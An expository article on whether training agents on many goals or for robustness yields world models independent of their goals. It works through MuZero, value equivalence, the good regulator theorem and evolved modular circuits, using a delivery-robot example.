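# Does training on many goals, or for robustness, produce world models that are independent of goals?

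## What a goal-independent world model is

A world model is information inside an agent that is sufficient to predict the consequences of the agent's actions. In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot. People often picture an agent's knowledge as separate from its objective, so that it could take up a new objective and keep using what it already knows, as a traveller who decides to visit the museum instead of the bank does not have to learn the city again. It is unclear whether training gives artificial agents anything like this separation, and the answer depends heavily on what "independent of goals" means.

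The doubt arises because end-to-end training adjusts all of an agent's internal parameters together to raise a single score. That score measures results, and doesn't separately reward the agent for representing the world accurately or for keeping its expectations apart from its objectives. Two agents that act alike therefore earn the same score, even if their world models differ.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program. Its dynamics function takes an internal state and a candidate move and returns the next internal state, so that the program can search through moves it has not made. The researchers trained MuZero to predict three quantities: the immediate reward, the value (roughly, the total reward still to come) and the policy (here, the move that the search would end up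 recommending). They did not require the internal state to match the true state of the game, or even to retain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero still played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in. The dynamics function clearly learned something about chess, but the training objective does not determine whether it learned how the game works or only what helps to predict reward, value and policy.

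Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes video generators, learned simulators and predictors of dynamics among the things called world models, and adds that even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who study agents that learn from reward, use the term more narrowly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any estimate, with bounded error, of the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to another.

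### A delivery robot and its errands

Suppose a delivery robot works in a small town with a river. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, which covers the robot's position and the condition of the streets. When the robot takes an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state *s'* with a transition probability written P(s' | s, a). Say the robot drives from Mill Corner towards the drawbridge. The bridge is down with probability 0.8, which lets the robot reach Market Square, and up with probability 0.2, which makes it wait on the bank. If the robot's internal estimate of the first probability is 0.75, its error is 0.05. A full list of these probabilities describes how the town responds to the robot but includes nothing about parcels, customers or deadlines, so one might hope that a single model could serve every errand.

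A policy is the rule that maps what the robot has observed to what it does. A robot that only carries bread from the bakery to the school needs a policy for that run alone. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the townspeople can ask the same robot for bread in the morning and letters in the afternoon. Some goals have several steps, such as fetching the key, opening the depot and carrying the crate to the station. The goal depth is the number of sub-goals the robot must achieve in order, which is three in this example. Alternatives do not add to the depth, so "hand the parcel to the customer or leave it with the neighbour" has a depth of one.

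Regret measures how far the robot falls short of the best possible performance. If the best policy would finish the crate errand before noon 90 per cent of the time and the robot does so 81 per cent of the time, its regret on the measure used by Richens and colleagues is 1 − 0.81/0.90, or 0.1. A regret bound caps this number. The measure is relative, so if even the best policy completes an errand only one time in ten, a robot that also succeeds one time in ten has zero regret. A cap on every goal is stricter than the same cap on the average over goals, which a robot may meet while failing some errands altogether.

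A distribution shift is a change in the environment that alters how the data arise. It can make a robot's predictions fail even if they have been excellent until then. Suppose that when a boat approaches, the keeper raises the bridge and a warning light flashes at Mill Corner. A robot that has watched this for a year can reliably infer from the flashing light that the bridge is up. Then the council rewires the light to flash every hour, whether or not a boat is coming, and the robot starts making unnecessary detours.

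The council intervened on the light by changing it from outside, whereas the robot had only observed it. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions as well as the correlations among variables. Here, it would include the fact that boats affect both the light and the bridge, but the light doesn't affect the bridge. A robot with such a model could work out that the rewired light gives no information about the bridge. Two robots might make identical predictions about the town before the rewiring but different ones afterward. The robot's own choices can also count as interventions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) treats taking an action as do(A = a), the notation for setting a variable rather than observing its value.

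### Content, storage and accuracy

In the weakest sense, independence in content, a world model is goal-independent if the knowledge is present whatever the goal. For example, a robot fetching bread still contains, in some form, the facts about the streets that it would need to deliver letters.

Now suppose the engineers give the robot no map. For each errand, they load a separate table that lists, for every corner, the corner to drive to next. The tables share nothing, and the robot consults one at a time. Together they still contain enough information for an engineer to draw a street map, because an entry that leads from Mill Corner to Church Corner shows that a street joins the two. If every corner is the destination of some errand and the tables give the quickest routes, the map will lack only streets that are not the quickest way between their own two ends. The tables also contain some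 information about the odds, since sending the robot over the bridge rather than round by the ring road makes sense if the bridge is usually open to traffic.

This robot lacks independence in storage, which requires the knowledge to be kept in one reusable part that serves every errand. When a street closes, the engineers must correct every table whose route used that street, while a robot with a map would need only one correction. This suggests a practical test for storage, which is to change a fact in one place and see whether behaviour changes on all the errands that depend on it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) makes much the same distinction between explicit world models, which an agent can query directly to simulate what would happen, and implicit ones, which influence behaviour from inside a policy without supporting such simulation. Richens and colleagues study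 a model that the policy encodes, and they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that some representations describe the world and direct action at the same time. A grocery list can serve as an inventory, which should match the bag, or as a shopping list, which the bag should match, but a hen's food call does both jobs at once, telling the chicks that food is here and bringing them to it. If a bee's only use for a nectar mark on its inner map is to fly there, the mark is also both a fact and an instruction. An entry in a route table is similar, since it records where a street leads and directs the robot down it. Millikan considers such representations more primitive than pure descriptions, because a pure description is useless to an animal that cannot combine it with a goal and infer what to do. A robot likewise needs a planner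 to use a map, so a robot with only one errand has little reason to store its map independently of its goal.

A world model can be stored separately from an agent's goals and still lack information that a new goal requires. For example, a robot might use a single map for every errand it has ever had, but the map covers only the streets between the bakery, the school and the station. Even if all the probabilities on the map are correct, it won't help the robot get to the hospital. MuZero's dynamics function is separate in this way. The design guarantees that this component exists, but training determines what it covers.

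The remaining sense is accuracy. A world model is goal-independent in accuracy if the direction of its errors does not depend on what the agent wants. This is a weaker requirement than being correct. Suppose a robot has seen the bridge only a few times and estimates a 0.7 chance that it is down, when the true chance is 0.8. The estimate is wrong, but the error is the same whatever the robot is carrying.

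Wishful error can arise without any malfunction. *Mismatched No More* (2021) studies a method that trains a dynamics model and a policy together for a shared objective tied to return, the total reward of a run. When events are partly random, the model that scores best on this objective differs from the truth. It gives each course of events a probability proportional to its true probability multiplied by its return. In the bridge example, the true chance that the bridge is down is 0.8. If a robot that delivers parcels across the river gets a return of 10 when the bridge is down and 2 when it is up, its best-scoring model puts the chance that the bridge is down at 8/(8 + 0.4), about 95 per cent. A robot that brings coffee to the bridge crew, who can come out only while the bridge is up, might instead get 2 when it is down and 10 when it is up. Its best-scoring model puts the chance that the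 bridge is down at 1.6/(1.6 + 2), about 44 per cent. The two estimates for the same bridge differ even if each robot keeps its estimate in a perfectly separate map.

The optimism in that method is a known property, and an adjusted reward keeps it from inflating the estimate of how well the policy will do. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds optimism deliberately, to make the agent explore. It takes DreamerV3, an agent that learns in imagination from a stored dynamics model, and adds a training term that makes the model assign higher probability to transitions that lead to better-than-expected returns. In both cases the agent stores a model of the dynamics, but the model is inaccurate. The robot with the route tables stores no such model, but its tables may well reflect the dynamics accurately if whoever drew them up used unbiased probabilities. The senses are still somewhat related, because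 a model with a strong enough bias contains little that anyone would call knowledge of the town.

### What a selection theorem can establish

Much of the evidence on this question takes the form of theorems about the internal structure that capable agents must have. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) introduced the name for them. A selection theorem describes which kinds of internal structure a selection process, such as natural selection or machine-learning training, will favor across some broad class of environments. "Structure" covers the agent's main components, how they connect, and how they relate to the physical machinery. It includes whether the agent has a world model and, if so, what data structure could represent it. A selection theorem may describe only the best-performing agents, without mentioning selection, on the understanding that selection pushes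 towards them. The selection theorems that matter most here show that any agent that reaches a given level of performance must have a particular internal structure.

Saying that a competent agent must have some structure, such as a world model, is different from saying that the structure would be useful or that training tends to produce it. Nayebi points out that the classical results on optimal control establish only that an agent *can* achieve the best performance by means of a world model, which leaves open whether another agent could do as well without one. A claim of necessity covers every agent that reaches the stated level of competence, whatever its design and history, so a single exception refutes it. Claims about what a particular training process tends to produce can be true despite exceptions, but they require evidence about that process. Even if every robot with regret below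 0.1 must represent the street map, it does not follow that any training run will ever produce such a robot.

It is reasonable to look for a proof that competent agents must have certain knowledge, since behaviour over many errands carries information about the town. It is harder to show that they must store that knowledge in one place. *towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a post on whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, notes that any well-performing policy could be matched by a giant look-up table that lists an action for every sequence of observations. The table would behave identically but have no meaningful internal parts, so competence alone cannot guarantee that knowledge is kept in one place. The post proposes ruling out such tables by limiting the length of the agent's description. If each observation is a single bit, a table covering sequences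 of 30 observations already needs more than a billion rows. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* adds that, with enough entries, a table takes a longer program than one that simply computes the answers. A size limit is a sensible assumption about real machines, but it must be added to the assumption that the agent performs well.

A designer also cannot separate a world model from preferences just by labelling them. Charlie Steiner, commenting on johnswentworth's post about AI models of human beings, observed that a programmer may label some parameters "world model" and others "preferences", but if training only minimises error, the contents need not match the labels.

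The designs that evolution or training tends to produce depend on how the search proceeds, as well as on which design scores highest. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, johnswentworth (2021) asks whether evolved agents have separate modules for world models and goals, and guesses that large agents in complex enough environments do. The argument is informal. Evolution and training both proceed by small steps, so they should mostly find designs that are broad (small changes to the parameters reduce performance only a little) and robust (small changes to the environment reduce it only a little). Such designs may tend to be modular, which means that they divide into parts with many connections inside them and few between them.

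### Varied goals and varied environments

Researchers have proposed two pressures that might separate an agent's knowledge from its goals. The first is training on varied goals. If a robot runs many different errands in the same town, they all draw on knowledge of the town, so it may be more efficient to learn that knowledge once and share it across errands. A wishful error that helps the robot deliver parcels may also hurt it when it fetches coffee. The second pressure is the demand to perform well when the environment changes, which penalises a robot that has learned what usually goes together but not what depends on what. Zhu includes both in the training problem for a general-purpose agent, which must earn high reward on average over tasks and over environments. The two demands are separate, since a robot may master every errand in one town and still perform badly in the next. The first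 pressure is present in simulated evolution under modularly varying goals (goals that change over time but recombine the same sub-problems) and in one of two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind. The other theorem concerns distribution shifts.

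## Why training on one goal leaves the world model undetermined

Suppose two agents can each take a sure 5 points or a gamble that pays either a prize or nothing. Agent A believes the gamble pays off with probability 0.5 and values the prize at 12. Agent B believes the probability is 0.6 and values the prize at 10. Both value the gamble at 6 (0.5 × 12 = 0.6 × 10 = 6), so both take it. They will make the same choice every time they get this offer, and so earn the same score in training, although at most one of them has the correct probability.

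Suppose a new goal makes the prize worth 9 to both agents. Agent A values the gamble at 4.5 and takes the sure 5, while Agent B values it at 5.4 and gambles. Adding this second goal lets us separate what the agents believe from what they want, which we could not do with the first goal alone.

The second goal still gives only a rough measure of belief. With a prize of 9, gambling is the better choice if the probability is above 5/9 (about 0.56), so Agent B's choice shows only that its belief is above 0.56. With a prize of 8, the threshold is 0.625, and Agent B would decline the gamble. An observer who saw both choices could place its belief between 0.56 and 0.625, and offering other prizes can narrow the range.

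The observer must also know what each prize is worth to the agent. If Agent A overvalues every prize by a fifth, it treats a prize of 9 as worth 10.8 and values the gamble at 5.4. It then makes the same choice as Agent B for every prize.

The same problem arises in deterministic environments. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the goal. The best achievable value of a square is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, every square three steps from the goal is worth 0.729. An agent that has learned these values knows that a move leads to a square worth 0.729, but if two squares have that value, the agent can't tell from the values which one the move leads to.

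### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem appears to rule out this ambiguity. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, which act on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. They claim in the abstract that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning it matches the system part for part. They conclude that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming a model of its environment. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

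Conant and Ashby prove a much weaker result. Let S be the state of the system and R the regulator's action, which together determine an outcome Z. They define regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. A regulator that reliably brings about the same bad outcome therefore counts as successful. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the state, R = h(S).

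To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the action whose outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses just one of them.

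This argument does not require the action to differ from state to state. For example, suppose a regulator must keep the inside of a box at a constant temperature while the weather outside is cold, mild or hot. It can run a heater, run a cooler or close an insulated lid, which keeps the temperature inside the same in any weather. A regulator that always closes the lid achieves zero entropy. Its action is also a function of the weather, one that assigns the same action to all three kinds. By the theorem's standard, this regulator is a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about the weather.

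Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the state S directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that just copied the state to its output would also count as a model. Wentworth first lets the regulator see only some data X about the state. The best action then depends only on the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the states after seeing X. This still shows only that the regulator behaves as if it works out these probabilities, and a different internal mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

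The more substantial repair makes the regulator store information before its task is revealed. The regulator receives X and stores a summary M. A second input Y then determines which task, or "game", it faces, and it must act on M and Y alone. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays every game optimally and that M contains as little information as possible. The games must also be varied enough that, whenever two values of X support different beliefs about S, the best strategy differs in at least one game. Under these conditions, M must correspond one to one with the posterior over S.

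The gamble shows how the memory requirement grows with the number of possible prizes. Let S be whether the gamble pays off, and suppose the regulator observes evidence about the odds before it observes the prize. If the prize is always 12, the regulator needs to store only whether the probability is above 5/12, which takes one bit. If the prize may be 12, 9 or 6, the thresholds are 5/12, 5/9 and 5/6, and the regulator must store which of four ranges the probability falls in, which takes two bits. If the prize may be any number above 5, then for any two probabilities there is a prize at which the best choice differs, so the regulator has to store the probability exactly.

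Wentworth's theorem gives a clear reason to expect varied tasks to produce independence in content, but it gives less support for independence in the other two senses. The set-up assumes that the regulator stores its knowledge in a single summary M. And because M only has to correspond one to one with the correct probabilities, a regulator could record 0.7 wherever the evidence supports 0.6, as long as it adjusted its thresholds to match. The theorem also requires optimal play and minimal memory, which are strong assumptions for a trained network.

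Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the 1970 theorem does not extend far beyond its original setting. They propose a replacement about how an outside observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation. Their theorem may apply to more agents, but it doesn't show that an agent has a separate internal part that serves as its model.

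### Value equivalence

Researchers in reinforcement learning have approached the matter from the other side, by asking how much a model can get wrong without harming the agent's plans. Their answer relies on value functions. A value function v gives each state a number, usually the discounted total reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards under some policy. Planning programs improve their estimates of these numbers with an update called the Bellman operator, which for a policy π is

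T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s') ].

Here E is the average over the actions a that the policy may choose and the next states s' that may follow, and r is the immediate reward. The new value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged in this way. The transition probabilities affect the new value only through this average.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A model that is value equivalent to the real environment is good enough for planning with those policies and functions, even if it is wrong in other ways. Adding a policy or a function can rule out some of these models but never admits new ones. The true model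 always qualifies, and it is the only one that does once the sets include all policies and all functions.

For example, suppose the delivery robot boards a ferry that lands at the north, east, south or west quay with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The probabilities sum to one, so a model has to get three independent numbers right. On a bread errand, landing at the north or east quay is worth 10 and landing at either of the others is worth nothing. If we ignore the discount and any immediate reward, the correct value of boarding is 7. Any model that gives north and east a combined probability of 0.7 produces this value, including one that puts 0.7 on north, 0.3 on south, and zero on east and west.

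A letter errand makes the north and south quays worth 10, and the correct value is 6. A model that values both errands correctly has one free number left. If it gives north a probability of x, it must give east 0.7 − x, south 0.6 − x and west x − 0.3, so x can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. A medicine errand makes only the north quay worth 10. The correct value is 4, so x must be 0.4, which leaves only the true distribution.

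Three value functions are enough here only because each one adds something new. An errand with quay values of 20, 10, 10 and 0 would just be the sum of the bread and letter scores, so any model that was right on those two errands would already give the correct answer, 13. An errand with equal values for all four quays would also add nothing, because every model gets it right.

Letcher and colleagues prove a general version of this count. If each action leads to one of at most N known next states, then N − 1 goals identify the probabilities for almost every choice of rewards. If the possible next states are unknown, 2N − 1 goals suffice. Grimm and colleagues do not use the fact that probabilities sum to one, so their bound is looser and requires four functions for four states. Their bound also shows that a new function can test the model's predictions only for actions that some policy in the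 set takes.

Letcher and colleagues also show that varied behaviour can't always replace varied goals. For any number of states from four upwards, they construct environments in which no single goal identifies the transition probabilities, even given the exact values for every policy and every discount factor. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, however, one goal is enough for almost every choice of rewards, because each state then has its own value and the value of a move identifies the state it leads to. The maze is ambiguous because its reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so many squares share a value. In experiments on FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly from one goal in a deterministic version, four in a version with wind and 20 in one with random teleporting.

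All of this assumes access to the agent's numerical values, but its choices alone contain less information. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what someone could infer from the best actions for every reward of a given type. If rewards depend only on the current state and the action, models with different transition probabilities can have the same best actions for every such reward. With four states and two actions in each, a model has 24 free numbers. If all the probabilities are above zero, the models that give the same best actions as the true one for every such reward form a family with 12 free numbers. Rewards that also depend on the next state usually identify the model exactly. The prize in the gamble is a reward of this type, because the agent gets it only if the gamble pays off. The type of goal therefore matters as well as the number of goals. Richens and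 colleagues likewise find that agents with only one-step goals need no world model.

Designers may have good reason to want a model that leaves things out, because a model of limited size cannot represent everything. Grimm and colleagues argue that such a model should use its capacity to represent whatever affects the agent's plans. They compared value-equivalent models with models trained to match observed transitions, using FourRooms, a catching game and a pole-balancing task. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had limited capacity. Limited capacity therefore works against goal-independence, and the effect should be strongest when an agent has few goals and a small model.

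*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement further, so that the model only has to give the correct value function for each policy in the set. Many models may then remain even if the set includes every policy, because a model can assign any dynamics to features that never affect reward, such as the background of an image. Yet the best policy in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment. This guarantee covers the reward that defined the values, but the same model could be useless for a new goal that depends on the background.

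Later work has tried to loosen this dependence on the reward. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) describe learned neural world models as generally tied to the training task. Their model predicts reward from a limited set of symbolic components, so it can adapt to new rewards defined over those components without further experience. *VPFlow* (2026) keeps value equivalence but makes it relative to a goal, so two predicted states are interchangeable if the agent's value function scores them equally for that goal.

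Value equivalence allows a model to have errors in any direction, as long as the required values are correct. This fault differs from that of the optimistic models described earlier, which are biased toward reward.

### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar policies

MuZero comes close to being a practical test of value equivalence, because it trains its dynamics function to predict reward, value and policy. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's training loss also lowers an upper bound on how far the model is from proper value equivalence. But their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy, whereas MuZero learns from the policies it has followed. If the policies with correct values don't include the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner may never find it.

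In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured the consequences. They trained 30 MuZero agents on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole for 100,000 steps, 30 on a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted reward that the model predicted with the reward that the real environment gave.

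They first tested the models on each agent's own policy. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon approached the number of steps the model was trained to predict (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had generated their training data.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The pattern was weaker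 in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

These errors limited what the agents could gain by planning. MuZero normally directs its search with a policy network, which picks out promising moves. In one test, He and colleagues weighted all moves equally instead, and estimated the value of positions by random play inside the model rather than with MuZero's value network. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy network restored, planning did somewhat better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout. The policy network seems to help planning partly by keeping the search among familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

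This is good evidence that MuZero's model depends on the policy that produced its data. It is less direct evidence about goals, because every test used the original reward. The study also covers only three fairly simple environments. A model with these errors can still work well for its original purpose. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that MuZero's dynamics network became less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning corrected for the errors.

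The training loss may contribute to the problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proved that the family of losses that includes MuZero's, as normally used, does not always recover the correct model or even the correct value function. The paper proposes a correction, but correcting the loss would not give the agent experience it never had.

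In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show how much the data matter for models that learn to predict what happens next instead of value. They trained each model on expert behaviour for one task and tested it on a different task with the same physics. In Push-T, for instance, the expert pushes a block to a target, while the new task, Avoid-T, requires the agent to move around without touching the block. The new tasks use positions and actions that are individually familiar from training but combine them in ways that the expert rarely did. Across four base tasks and eight variants, every type of model showed failures.

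Some of the failures came from reading the images, so the researchers also trained predictors that received the true state directly. These predictors planned about as well as before, or better, on new tasks that involved only free movement. They planned worse on tasks that required contact with objects, where their prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand.

Nam and colleagues suggest an explanation that also fits the delivery robot. If the robot always drives onto the bridge when it reaches Mill Corner, a model can predict its next position from the corner alone, without learning what the steering does. To test this explanation, the researchers held the state fixed, varied the action and measured how much their model's predictions changed. The predictions changed less in regions where the training goal had strongly constrained the expert's behaviour. More data from the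 same errand would do little to correct such a model, because the robot would keep making the same turn. An errand that sent it the other way at Mill Corner would provide data on what a different action does there, and would also add a new value function for the model to get right.

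## How changing goals produced modular networks in simulated evolution

Varied goals can require an agent to know more about its surroundings without requiring it to keep that knowledge in one place, as the robot with the route tables shows. Training on many goals might still tend to produce shared parts, and some of the best-known evidence for this comes from biologists' simulations of evolution. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, described the first of these experiments in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005).

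Kashtan and Alon wanted to explain why real organisms are modular at many scales, while simulated evolution usually produces tangled systems that nobody can divide into parts with separate functions. *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of their work that many later posts on AI alignment link to, gives the example of bacteria, in which swapping one receptor circuit for another makes the cell follow a different chemical.

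Kashtan described how these simulations work in an interview for Scitizen's *Varying Environments Can Speed Up Evolution* (2007). Each genome is a string of bits that encodes a network. The program scores every network on how well it achieves a goal, gives the higher-scoring genomes a better chance to replicate, and applies random mutations to produce the next generation. It repeats this cycle, often for thousands of generations.

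### Logic circuits and a tiny retina

In one set of experiments the networks were logic circuits made of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The circuit received four inputs and had to compute

G1 = (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z).

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the right output is 1 when x differs from y and w differs from z. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows a typical circuit evolved towards this goal alone. The circuit is compact, with ten gates, and does not divide into modules.

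In the other condition, the goal switched every 20 generations between G1 and

G2 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z).

Both goals contain the same two XOR sub-problems and differ only in how they combine the answers. Goals that vary in this way are called modularly varying. The circuits that evolved under them were less compact, with 11 gates in Kashtan and colleagues' example, but had three clear modules. One computed x XOR y, another w XOR z, and the third combined the two results with AND or OR, depending on the current goal. After the goal switched, mutations that rewired a few connections spread quickly through the population.

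Switching between the two goals requires moving only two connections. Let p and q be the outputs of the two XOR modules, and let the third module consist of two NAND gates that feed a final one. If each of the first two gates receives both p and q, the module computes p AND q. If one receives p twice and the other receives q twice, the module computes p OR q. Four NAND gates are enough for each XOR module, so 11 are enough for the whole circuit. The two goals give different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so after a switch from G1 to G2, a circuit that was perfect for G1 is wrong on half of the inputs until those two connections change.

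Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks to recognise objects on a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. The left and right halves of the retina each contain an object if their four pixels match one of a set list of patterns. One goal was to report whether both halves contained an object, and the other was to report whether at least one did. The two goals again share the same sub-problems, detecting an object on the left and detecting one on the right, and networks that evolved under switching goals again had a module for each. Networks that evolved towards a single goal mixed the pixels from both sides.

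When successive goals shared no sub-problems, evolution usually produced neither modular networks nor good solutions. Kashtan and colleagues call this evolutionary confusion.

### The modularity score

To measure how modular a network is, Kashtan and Alon adapted a score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan had devised for finding communities in networks. It compares the share of connections that lie inside the network's parts with the share that would lie there by chance, if every node kept its number of connections but had random partners. For a given division into parts, the score is

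Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

where L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside one part, d is the number of connection ends attached to that part's nodes, and the sum runs over all the parts. The network's score is the highest Q that any division gives.

A network of six nodes that form two triangles, with one connection between the triangles, has seven connections. Each triangle contains three of the connections and seven of the 14 connection ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. A ring of six nodes with one connection across the middle also has seven connections, and it also has two nodes with three connections and four nodes with two, but its best division gives a Q of only about 0.12.

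Raw scores also depend on a network's size and number of connections. Kashtan and Alon therefore subtracted the typical score of comparable random networks and divided the result by its largest possible value. On the rescaled measure, Q_m, a network with no modular structure scores about 0 and a perfectly modular one scores 1. The modular structures in the 2009 study typically score above 0.2.

The score is based only on connections, so two densely connected clusters would get a high score even if neither computed anything recognisable by itself. The evolved circuits are better evidence than a high score alone, because each of their modules solves a sub-problem that an engineer can name.

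### Why modules disappear under one goal and persist under several

Suppose evolution towards G1 has reached a modular circuit. Many possible mutations would add a connection between modules, and at almost any time at least one of them improves the score slightly. Selection keeps that mutation even though it makes the modules less separate. The score doesn't reward separateness, so no selection pressure restores it. Kashtan and colleagues report that simulations that start with a modular solution quickly lose it for this reason. They add that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better.

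For G1, evolution probably produced a non-modular circuit more because such circuits are numerous than because they are compact. A modular circuit made of two four-gate XORs and a two-gate AND has ten gates, the same number as the non-modular one that evolved. Evolution could have found the modular circuit without any penalty for size, but it was more likely to find one of the many non-modular ones.

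Switching goals changes which mutations last. For example, a mutation might let the gates that compute x XOR y also use w, in a way that helps when the final step is AND. This mutation may spread while the goal is G1. Once the goal becomes G2, it causes errors, and the circuits that have it need several more mutations to recover. Circuits with separate XOR modules only need to rewire their last few gates, so they recover sooner and leave more descendants. After many switches, most circuits in the population are a few mutations away from a solution to each goal, even though the score at any moment depends only on the current goal.

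### The smallest case of the solvable model

Logic circuits are too complicated for an exact analysis, so Kashtan and colleagues studied a simpler system that turns a list of input numbers, v, into a list of output numbers by multiplying it by a matrix A. Each entry of A is the strength of the connection from one input to one output. The matrix is modular if the inputs and outputs fall into groups with no connections between them. For a goal that requires input v to give output u, the fitness is

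F(A) = F0 − |Av − u|² − ε × (sum of the squared entries of A).

F0 is the highest possible benefit, the next term is the error in the output, and the last term is a penalty for building connections. ε is small because getting the right output matters much more than reducing this penalty.

The smallest case has two inputs and two outputs. The "same-sign goal" requires the input (1, 1) to give the output (1, 1). If the two connections to the first output have strengths a and b, that output is a + b, which must equal 1. In the modular solution a is 1 and b is 0, so the first output depends only on the first input. Setting both a and b to ½ also gives the right output, and it halves the penalty on connection strengths, because ½² + ½² is ½ while 1² + 0² is 1. The same is true of the second output, so the total penalty is 2ε for the modular matrix and ε for the non-modular one. Evolution towards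 this goal alone therefore ends with each output depending equally on both inputs.

Let the "opposite-sign goal" require the input (1, −1) to give the output (1, −1). Now a − b must equal 1, and the cheapest solution is a = ½ and b = −½, which is not modular either. The only pair of values that satisfies both goals is a = 1 and b = 0. If the goals alternate rapidly and each applies half of the time, the average error in the first output is

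½(a + b − 1)² + ½(a − b − 1)² = (a − 1)² + b².

The cross-connection strength, b, now contributes only error, so its best value is zero. Each goal alone favours a non-modular solution, but the two goals share a modular one, and alternating between the goals selects that shared solution.

The model also explains how evolution can keep a solution to a goal that it is not currently selecting for. Kashtan and colleagues assume that the matrix climbs the slope of the fitness function, so it changes fastest where the slope is steepest. Under the same-sign goal, a + b approaches its target at a rate of 4 + 2ε, but a − b shrinks at a rate of only 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the distance between a + b and its target halves in about 0.17 units of time, while a − b takes about 35 to halve.

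Suppose the system begins with no connections. The same-sign goal quickly brings a and b to ½. When the opposite-sign goal replaces it, a − b quickly rises from 0 to 1, while a + b stays close to 1 because the new goal doesn't directly affect it and the penalty on connections reduces it only slowly. The result is a = 1 and b = 0. This works as long as the goals switch well before the slow change is complete, which takes about 1/ε, or 100 time units here. If one goal stays in place much longer than that, the effect of the other fades and the modules decay.

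Larger systems behave similarly. In an example with three inputs and three outputs, the modular matrix has a penalty of 5ε, while the best non-modular solution to one of the goals has a penalty of about 3.7ε. In a system with N inputs, a goal that specifies k input-output pairs leaves N − k slow directions. A fixed goal with fewer than N pairs therefore always leaves some slow directions, but several goals that together supply N independent pairs leave none. This is much the same count as in the ferry example, with input-output pairs in place of errands.

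Switching between two random goals in this model almost always leaves the matrix satisfying neither. In the three-input example, the settings that satisfy one goal form a line in the space of possible connection strengths. The lines for two unrelated goals almost never meet, so the matrix ends up near the place where they come closest.

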